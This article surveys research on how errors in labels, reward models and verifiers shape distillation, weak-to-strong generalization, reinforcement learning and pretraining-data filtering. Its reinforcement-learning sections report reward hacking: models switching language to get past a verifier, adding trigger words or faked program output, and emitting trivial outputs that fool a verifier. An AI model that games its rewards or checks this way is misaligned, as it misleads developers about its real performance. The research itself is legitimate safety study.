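Across the ten sources other than human annotation, the rankings by label error and by student error closely matched, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the small student. Ten annotated clips were enough to identify the two specialist models as the best sources in 95% of random draws, but not to tell which was better. Students trained on either specialist's labels did at least as well as students trained on the human annotation, and for the larger student Gaze-LLE's advantage over human annotation was statistically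 significant. Students could also imitate Gaze-LLE's labels more closely than the human ones. Lewis and Fu don't know why, but labels that are easier to learn can apparently make up for moderate errors.

Another of their tests produced a purely systematic error. The researchers gave InternVL3 a prompt that included the position of a second person's face, and the model returned that position for 93.4% of the examples with a second person. Its labels were fairly good when people were looking at each other, with an error of 0.149, and very poor when they were looking at objects, with an error of 0.403. The small student model's errors were 0.168 and 0.397, so it had learned the same pattern of errors almost exactly.

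Replacing only the labels the labeller is unsure about doesn't reliably fix these problems. When Lewis and Fu replaced about half of an object detector's labels with human ones, choosing the least confident labels left a larger error (0.134) than choosing at random (0.118). In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) replaced a language model's most uncertain labels with correct ones, and the students' average accuracy fell on three of four datasets, by up to 2.3 points. Replacing the labels that changed when they varied the examples in the prompt worked much better. On product categories, it raised the student's accuracy from 92.7% to 95.1%, close to the 96.3% achieved with correct labels.

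Lu and Smith also compared labellers with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. On product categories, switching to the larger labeller raised the student's accuracy from 66.1% to 92.7%. On offensive tweets, the student's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.9%, although accuracy with the larger labeller varied by about five points between runs. The students stopped improving early as the amount of data grew, which Lu and Smith attribute to systematic errors in the labels.

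Better labels matter most when student models copy them. In *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026), students returned the label they had learned for more than 97% of queries, regardless of the label's source. A student that copies labels this closely cannot average out their errors, and better labels accounted for most of the 13 to 15 points that students gained.

### Learning a teacher's probabilities

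In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all classes, not just its top choice. Like the soft targets used for speech, these probabilities show which classes resemble each other.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the standard version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A network gives each class i a raw score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities with

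pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, so small differences between unlikely classes have more influence on the student. In a speech-recognition test, a network trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels classified 44.5% of short stretches of sound correctly. With a teacher's probabilities as targets it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a network trained on all the data. The teacher itself had learned from the full dataset, so the probabilities passed on some of what it had learned there.

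In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) explain why this works and what makes a good teacher. Suppose 60% of reviews with a certain wording are complaints. An ordinary label for one such review is either "complaint" or "praise", partly by chance. If the student learned from the true probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, its training loss would have the same average but vary less between samples of data. Real teachers only estimate these probabilities. Menon and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the student's training loss and its expected loss. One part of the bound shrinks as the data grows. The other part depends on how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones, and more data doesn't reduce it.

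By this argument, a teacher should be judged more by its probabilities than by its top choices, and the two measures can favour different teachers. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of review, and 60% of the first kind are complaints but only 10% of the second. The student is too simple to tell the two kinds apart, so it learns the average of the teacher's probabilities and gives every review the same label.

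| | Probability of a complaint, first kind | Probability of a complaint, second kind | Teacher's accuracy | Average the student learns | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.60 | 0.10 | 75% | 0.35 | 65% |
| Overconfident teacher | 1.00 | 0.10 | 75% | 0.55 | 35% |
| Cautious teacher | 0.45 | 0.10 | 65% | 0.275 | 65% |

The overconfident teacher makes the best possible top choices, but its student labels every review a complaint and is right only 35% of the time. The cautious teacher makes the wrong top choice for the first kind of review, but its probabilities are closer to the truth, and its student does as well as this simple design allows. Higher accuracy therefore helps in distillation when it comes with better probabilities. In this example, a student that could tell the two kinds of review apart would do better with the overconfident teacher, so accuracy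 matters more for a capable student.

### Stronger teachers and weaker students

Label smoothing lowers a teacher's training target for the correct class from 100% to something like 90% and spreads the remainder evenly over the other classes. It often makes the teacher more accurate, but Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) that students learned less from teachers trained this way. Their explanation is that smoothing erases information about which wrong classes an item resembles.

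The teacher's size can also be a problem. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that larger and more accurate image classifiers often did not make better teachers, and that stopping a large teacher's training early could help. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, got better small students by first distilling the large teacher into a medium-sized model and then that model into the student. These results suggest that a small student may be unable to imitate a very strong teacher. Too little training of the student may be part of the explanation, since Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2022) obtained excellent students from large teachers by distilling for far longer than usual.

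*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) examined the question in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. It gives a formula that predicts the student's cross-entropy, a measure of how well its probabilities fit real text, from the student's size, the amount of training text and the teacher's own cross-entropy. The teacher's size mattered only through its cross-entropy, which is consistent with the argument for judging teachers by their probabilities. But as the teacher's cross-entropy fell, the student improved at first and then got worse once the teacher was too far ahead of what the student could learn. Larger students trained on more text could benefit from stronger teachers.

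Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary pretraining on text. Distillation is more efficient if a suitable teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. Ordinary pretraining is more efficient if a developer has to train a teacher for a single student.

### When the student is stronger than the teacher

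Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied the reverse arrangement in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and finetuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also finetuned the large model on correct labels. Their measure is

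performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

where the strong ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or 50%. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative score means it is worse. The measure can flatter small gains, since a student at 87% between a teacher at 85% and a ceiling of 88% has recovered 67% of the gap.

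Plain finetuning of GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap on a range of language tasks. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's, raised this to nearly 80%. But reward models for ChatGPT seldom recovered more than a fifth of the gap, and on chess puzzles the students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of it. More accurate teachers generally produced better students, so label accuracy does help here, but how much it helped depended heavily on the task.

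The same formula can be applied to the earlier experiments by using the labels' score in place of the teacher's. The end model for Amazon and Google listings recovered about 64% of the gap between its labels' score and that of a perfectly supervised model. Khan and Misri's student recovered about 51% with 20% random errors and −7% with 20% confusable errors, although the labels were equally accurate in both cases.

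Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a simple relation for models that predict numbers and measure error by squared distance:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly has the same error as the teacher. Training picks the point closest to the teacher's predictions within the set of functions the student can learn. If that set is convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and includes the truth, the lines from this point to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem then gives this bound. If the set doesn't include the truth, disagreement with the teacher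 may only show that the student can't learn the task.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions for classification that resemble the star-ratings example. The student corrects a wrong label if most similar items have correct labels and the student tends to treat similar items alike. It can also extend correct labels to items the teacher didn't cover. But it learns the wrong labels if they fill a region it can easily recognise. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related result for linear models. The student inherits the teacher's random error in features they share, but the error in features the student lacks shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows.

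Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. They warn that this may not hold for human supervision, because language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, including its mistakes, and may imitate human errors much more easily than those of a small model.

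## Classifiers used as rewards in reinforcement learning

A model trained with a classifier as its reward generates the outputs that the classifier scores, so it can learn to produce more of whatever the classifier overrates. The classifier's error rate can therefore rise during training even though the classifier hasn't changed, whereas a student trained on a teacher's labels learns from a fixed set of mistakes.

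### The training loop

In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones likelier. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi give its central formula, which apart from a small constant is

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

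Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and a verifier accepts two of them, giving those a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight answers, or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

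The formula uses only the verifier's decisions, so if one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same advantage as the right one. This can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises while performance on the intended task falls.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* when average reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls. Let p be the share of answers the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 30%. The average reward rises, but the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%. The rise in accepted errors can reinforce itself, because these errors influence each update in proportion to how common they already are.

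Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't detect the problem from training records alone, because the prompts, answers and rewards would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. The developer therefore needs some outside check of correctness.

### Moderately accurate reward models

In an early experiment, reward models of moderate accuracy produced better language models than the most accurate ones did. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small language models to write long answers to factual questions. They used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied how long they trained each one. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. The finding held on all three tasks.

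The evidence is fairly weak because other reward models scored the results. Their accuracies were about 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than those of the most accurate reward models in the experiment. All the reward models also shared one design, and all the questions came from one dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but they did not isolate that cause.

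On relevance and completeness, the reward model that gave the best language model produced more varied rewards than the most accurate one, but on factuality its rewards were less varied.

### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues developed a theory of why the spread of rewards matters. They define reward variance, for a given prompt, as

reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)²

where both averages are over answers drawn from the model in training. Reward variance is large when the reward model clearly separates the answers that this model is likely to write. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so two reward models can have the same accuracy and very different variance.

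Suppose a model writes one of four answers to a prompt, each about a quarter of the time. It almost never writes an expert answer or gibberish.

| Answer | Chance of writing it | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | almost 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good | 25% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Fair | 25% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Weak | 25% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Poor | 25% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Gibberish | almost 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

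Both reward models rank all six answers correctly and use the full range from 0 to 1. But most of B's range separates answers that the model being trained never writes. The reward variance is 0.085 for A and 0.00085 for B.

The size of each update depends on how far an answer's reward is from the average, which is 0.5 here. The good answer's reward is 0.40 above average with A and 0.04 above average with B, so B's update towards that answer is a tenth as strong. After one update with the same learning rate, the chance of the good answer rises from 25% to 27.6% with A and to 25.3% with B.

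When the variance is low, the updates start small, and Razin and colleagues prove that they can't grow quickly. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3. With a variance 100 times smaller, that minimum is about 4.6 times as long, and the actual delay can be longer.

They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. A separate high-quality reward model stood in for human preferences and supplied the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. The table shows three of the first five models, the sixth, and the true reward.

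| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

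The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps between its rewards raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on the public dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

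These correlations come from only a few reward models. Among the five trained ones, ranking by variance gives the same order as ranking by accuracy on the model's own answers, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. The reward model with shrunken gaps is a clearer test, because it was perfectly accurate and the model trained with it still improved slowly.

The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate reward models and sometimes fell. High variance speeds up learning, but accuracy helps determine whether that learning improves the true reward. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's own reward the most but not the true reward, because the reward model was inaccurate.

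Reward variance also depends on the language model. A reward model may give clearly different rewards to one model's usual answers but similar rewards to another's. Of four public reward models, the best one differed between language models. Accuracy matters more in best-of-N sampling, where a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. This method uses only the order of the rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

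### Rescaling rewards within a group

GRPO removes the difference between reward models A and B because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If a group contains one of each of the four likely answers, the standard deviation is 0.29 with A and 0.029 with B, and the good answer gets an advantage of 1.37 with both. Razin and colleagues used a different algorithm, RLOO, in their main experiments. RLOO compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

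They also repeated one experiment after rescaling the reward models to have the same average variance at the start. Higher reward variance before rescaling was still associated with faster learning, so the overall size of the rewards can't be the whole explanation. But they rescaled each reward model by a single number, whereas GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt separately.

Rescaling strengthens the low-variance reward model's updates, but it also magnifies noise, which makes those updates unreliable. Suppose every reward from A and B includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. That error makes up about 1% of the variance in A's rewards but about half of the variance in B's, and rescaling amplifies it along with the signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the random variation in each update has a minimum inversely proportional to the reward variance.

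Experiments on whether to divide by the standard deviation have had mixed results. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better and more varied answers without the division when the rewards came from a reward model trained on preferences. With rare but error-free rewards, the division made little difference. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, found that the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, but saw no statistically clear difference at 7 billion. Rescaling doesn't help when all the rewards in a group are identical.

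Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, object that variance is useful only between answers of different quality. Their example is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several equally good answers. One leading reward model gave −1.3 to one champion, −19.3 to another and −18.8 to a player who had not won. Training on these rewards would teach a model to prefer one correct answer over another, and rescaling would strengthen these preferences wherever the real differences were small.

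They therefore split accuracy into two measures. Discriminative ability is how often the reward model scores the better of two unequal answers higher, and specificity is how often it gives two equally good answers nearly the same score. A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and very poor specificity. Standard tests mostly contain pairs in which one answer is better, so they mainly measure discriminative ability.

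Viswanathan and colleagues also tried grouping similar rewards and treating those in each group as tied. On two maths tests and one instruction-following test, training on the grouped rewards was never significantly worse than training on the original ones, and often much better. Grouping reduces the total variance, so the gains are hard to explain if more variance is always better.

### Benchmark scores for reward models

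Tests of reward models can still be useful when the models differ greatly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training with reward models of several sizes, up to 72 billion parameters, and the largest gave the best chatbot. The report calls the public reward-model test RewardBench a useful guide overall, but a higher score did not always mean a better chatbot. Some of the differences came from reward hacking. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the chatbot raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

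Small differences in accuracy are less informative. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, the accuracy of their verdicts had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the language models trained with these reward models. The correlation was 0.95 for a score that also included the soundness of the reasoning. But the accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and accuracy would probably have predicted quality better over a wider range.

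The choice of test also matters. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences predicted the results of training for personalised answers significantly better than other benchmarks.

### Random errors in verifiers

A verifier usually gives a reward of either 1 or 0, so its errors are accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. If those errors are random, the expected reward is higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one by J, the verifier's recall minus its false-positive rate. Gupta and Joshi explain that subtracting the group average then leaves a learning signal exactly J times as strong as with a perfect verifier.

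Dividing by the standard deviation changes this somewhat, because random errors then shrink the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers more on problems the model seldom solves. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. On a problem the model gets right half the time, the gap falls from 2.0 to 1.2, or 60% of its original size. On a problem it gets right 10% of the time, the gap falls from 3.3 to 1.4, or 41%.

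In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested J on code generation by adding random errors to the rewards. The model learned when J was positive, didn't learn when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative, as the theory predicts. But the final score also depended on the type of error. At a J of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

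Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. A Qwen model trained this way still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, while correct rewards brought it to 75.9%. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

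In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time and penalised models for moving away from their starting point. Gupta and Joshi point out that such constraints can turn a delay into a permanent loss. El Mansouri and colleagues also left out a standard limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about six points in a short test.

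A model can improve after training even when the rewards are uninformative. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen maths model completely random rewards, and its score on the same standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so many results on older maths tests may be weaker evidence about verifiers than they seem.

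### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues generated new sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, to avoid test questions the models might already have seen. A program can check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add errors of their choice to the verifier and still measure true performance. With a perfect verifier, a Qwen model and an OLMo model both improved from about 20% correct to about 90% during training.

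| Outcome | True performance | Verifier errors that led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Rises as fast as with a perfect verifier | Almost none |
| Delay | Rises more slowly to a similar level | Moderate random errors; rejecting correct answers in a common format |
| Plateau | Rises, then stops at a lower level | Accepting answers close to the right one; accepting any answer with the word "Certainly" |
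| Collapse | Eventually falls, sometimes to almost zero | Accepting any answer with the word "python" |

False rejections did little lasting harm when the model could find a way around them. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Its error rate soon fell because the Qwen model switched to Chinese and the OLMo model learned to confuse the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. If a verifier rejects every answer on a whole subject, the model can't avoid rejection so easily, and it learns nothing about that subject.

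The two keyword errors have the same form but had very different effects. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% after training with a perfect verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. With "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and usually still did the sum properly. Learning stopped once nearly every answer contained the word and so earned a reward. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. Training rewarded this habit, which replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that had produced correct answers.

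Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = (1 / |S_t|) × the sum of A*(y) over the answers y in S_t

Here t is a trigger such as a keyword, S_t is the set of answers that contain it, |S_t| is the number of answers in that set, and A* is the advantage calculated from the true rewards. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are correct. A correct answer then has a true advantage of 2 and a wrong one has −0.5. If ten answers contain "Certainly" and four of those are correct, the conditional advantage is (4 × 2 − 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5. If ten contain "python" and all are wrong, the conditional advantage is −0.5.

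The team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a positive advantage could also cause a plateau, because they became more common as the model learned to answer correctly. Rare triggers with a negative advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing how the model already behaves, which a verifier's error rate doesn't measure.

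In one comparison, the verifier with fewer errors led to worse performance. Both verifiers accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. When the verifier accepted them on either side, performance plateaued. The verifier that accepted them on one side only accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but performance ended up lower, especially for the OLMo model. Accepting errors on both sides rewards answers centred on the right one, while accepting them on one side pushes the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

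Occasional use of the perfect verifier helped. When it was used for one step in ten, performance that would otherwise have plateaued mostly improved after a delay, but preventing collapse required using it for half the steps. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### A more accurate verifier that gave a worse model

The keyword errors were artificial, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed reward hacking with a verifier that they had trained for ordinary use. They began with programs that use fixed rules to compare a model's final answer with the correct one. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were correct (their precision), but the programs accepted only 86% of correct answers on average (their recall), because they could miss equivalents such as "3 hours" and "180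 minutes". Recall was even lower on answers from stronger models.

The team therefore added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected, and used it both before and after finetuning it to verify answers. The table gives the model's precision and recall on rejected answers, and the best average score that a 7-billion-parameter model reached on six maths benchmarks after training with each verifier.

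| Verifier | Precision on rejected answers | Recall on rejected answers | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules, then the untuned model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rules, then the finetuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

Finetuning the verifier improved both its precision and recall, but most of the benefit of adding a language model disappeared. To find out why, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, a much larger model whose judgments had agreed closely with people's, to judge 1,000 answers at each stage of training. For about 450 steps, the finetuned verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's. Then the verifier's rewards jumped, while GPT-4o's fell steeply towards the end of training. The model being trained had learned to produce trivial outputs that contained no real answer but that the verifier accepted.

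The score of 55.6 understates the damage because it comes from the best point in the run, not the end. On a second set of problems, using the finetuned verifier lowered the score from 58.7 to 55.5.

The team had measured precision and recall on another model's ordinary attempts at maths problems. Those attempts include few if any trivial outputs, so the test could not have revealed the weakness. The team later tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of deliberately misleading answer. Finetuning had made this verifier easier to fool with several of them, and the success rate of one kind rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

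The untuned verifier also failed many of these tests, even though the team saw no reward hacking when training with it. The team suspects the model being trained was too weak to find the flaws. If so, the untuned verifier's better result might not hold for a stronger model.

Higher accuracy did not itself cause the problem. The verifier xVerify had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78 on the rejected answers, better than either version in the table. It gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and the misleading answers almost never fooled it. In training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer a verifier's written reasoning, which would make verifiers that give only a verdict harder to fool.

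### Cases where greater accuracy helped

The untuned verifier in that experiment is also evidence that reducing errors can help. It accepted some correct answers that the rules had missed, and the model trained with it scored 2.3 points higher, though training took 25.7% longer. The difference persisted with further training. On general science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

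Larger differences in accuracy have clearer effects. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of language-model verifiers correlated with the results of training on maths. According to Gupta and Joshi, verifiers that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, and those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast on open-ended questions. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric (a list of criteria), and a verifier decided which criteria an answer met. The stronger verifier agreed with a panel of three leading language models on 92% of criteria in both subjects, and the weaker one on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

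At regular points in training, the team calculated what share of the criteria that the verifier had newly counted as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weaker verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger verifier reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended.

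The initial test showed which verifier was better but underestimated how much better. Before training, the weaker verifier wrongly credited about twice as many criteria as the stronger one in medicine and nearly four times as many in science. During training, it wrongly credited about seven times as many overall. Both verifiers made nearly the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted something merely related to what the criterion required.

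A verifier that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward worse answers if the rubric is poor. Language models that judged the answers without a rubric preferred the original model's answers, even to those of the model trained with the stronger verifier. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mainly rewarded completeness.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a form of accuracy that predicted much of the damage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and the team could calculate exactly which ones had determined the decision. An explanation's true score measures how well the features it cites match the ones that determined the decision.

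Before training, the team tested each verifier on explanations written for this purpose, including good ones, incomplete ones and ones padded with irrelevant features. They calculated its selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. The model's true score before training was 0.73. The table gives two scores where the team ran the training twice.

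| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to explain the decision | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
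| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Apart from the last row, a higher selection error generally went with a worse result. The verifier that checked only the decision was no better than chance at comparing explanations, but it did less damage because it soon stopped providing a training signal. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so the rewards in a group were usually equal, and 137 of the 150 training steps had no signal.

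The direction of the errors mattered too. The verifier that looked only for missing features and the one that checked only whether the cited features were enough both overrated padded explanations, and the model learned to cite more features, sometimes eight where three were enough. For the same selection error and share of useful training steps, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them.

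Selection error, a kind of standalone accuracy, probably worked well here because the test included padded explanations, which training later encouraged. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and another language model, verifiers that overrated explanations again did more damage, but the size of the effect differed. In the original experiment, the verifier that checked only whether the cited features were enough lowered the true score by about 0.22 relative to training with the exact verifier. In ten further runs, it lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.10, and the team could not explain the difference.

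## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Developers filter pretraining data for safety so that a model never learns a hazardous subject, such as how to make a biological weapon, but still learns the related sciences. They start with the data because knowledge is hard to remove later. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them, and users can often extract it with a clever prompt or a little further training.

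Both kinds of classifier error are harmful here. If the filter misses a dangerous document, the model can learn some of the knowledge that the filter was meant to remove. False alarms are mostly documents on related subjects, because a paper on vaccine design shares much of its vocabulary with a paper on making a virus more infectious. Too many false alarms could make the model useless to a vaccine researcher.

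Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show any real dangerous ability. They wanted the models to know as little medicine as possible but still know related subjects, especially biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and infectious disease as medicine, but not psychology, public health or genetics with no medical use. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

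### Labelling single tokens

Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never sees the token.

To train a token classifier, they first needed labels for individual tokens. They ran documents through Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into thousands of separate features. One language model described what each feature responds to, and another picked out the medical descriptions. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical features.

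A token counts as medical if at least two medical features activate on it at least four standard deviations above their average. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate any medical feature, even weakly, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" gets the label, not just its last word.

Labelling the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. Classifying a token requires the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program. So they trained one small language model to process text from left to right and another from right to left, and fitted a linear classifier to the internal activity of both.

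### A lower test score and a better filter

The finished token classifier had an F1 of 0.894, while a document classifier built on the same pair of language models had an F1 of 0.941. The scores are not directly comparable, because the token labels came from Gemma's features and the document labels came from Claude Sonnet 4. Still, a team with only these scores would probably have chosen the document classifier.

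Rathi and Radford compared the resulting models by their compute slowdown. They measured how the loss on medical text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, falls as unfiltered models get more training compute. For each filtered model, they then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

compute slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

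The largest models trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as unfiltered models trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. With token removal, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth.

The difference in loss is smaller than these numbers suggest, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a 30-fold slowdown means a loss 19% higher than that of an unfiltered model of the same size, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss 56% higher. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to be extrapolated beyond the data. Compute grows with roughly the square of model size in this kind of training, so the smallest unfiltered model would have used only about 900 times less compute than the largest.

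The token filter also worked better on other tests. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams down to around chance, but the document-filtered model scored higher than the token-filtered one on one of the exams and on a set of general medical questions. Token filtering made answers to common health questions about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a milder effect. One token-filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

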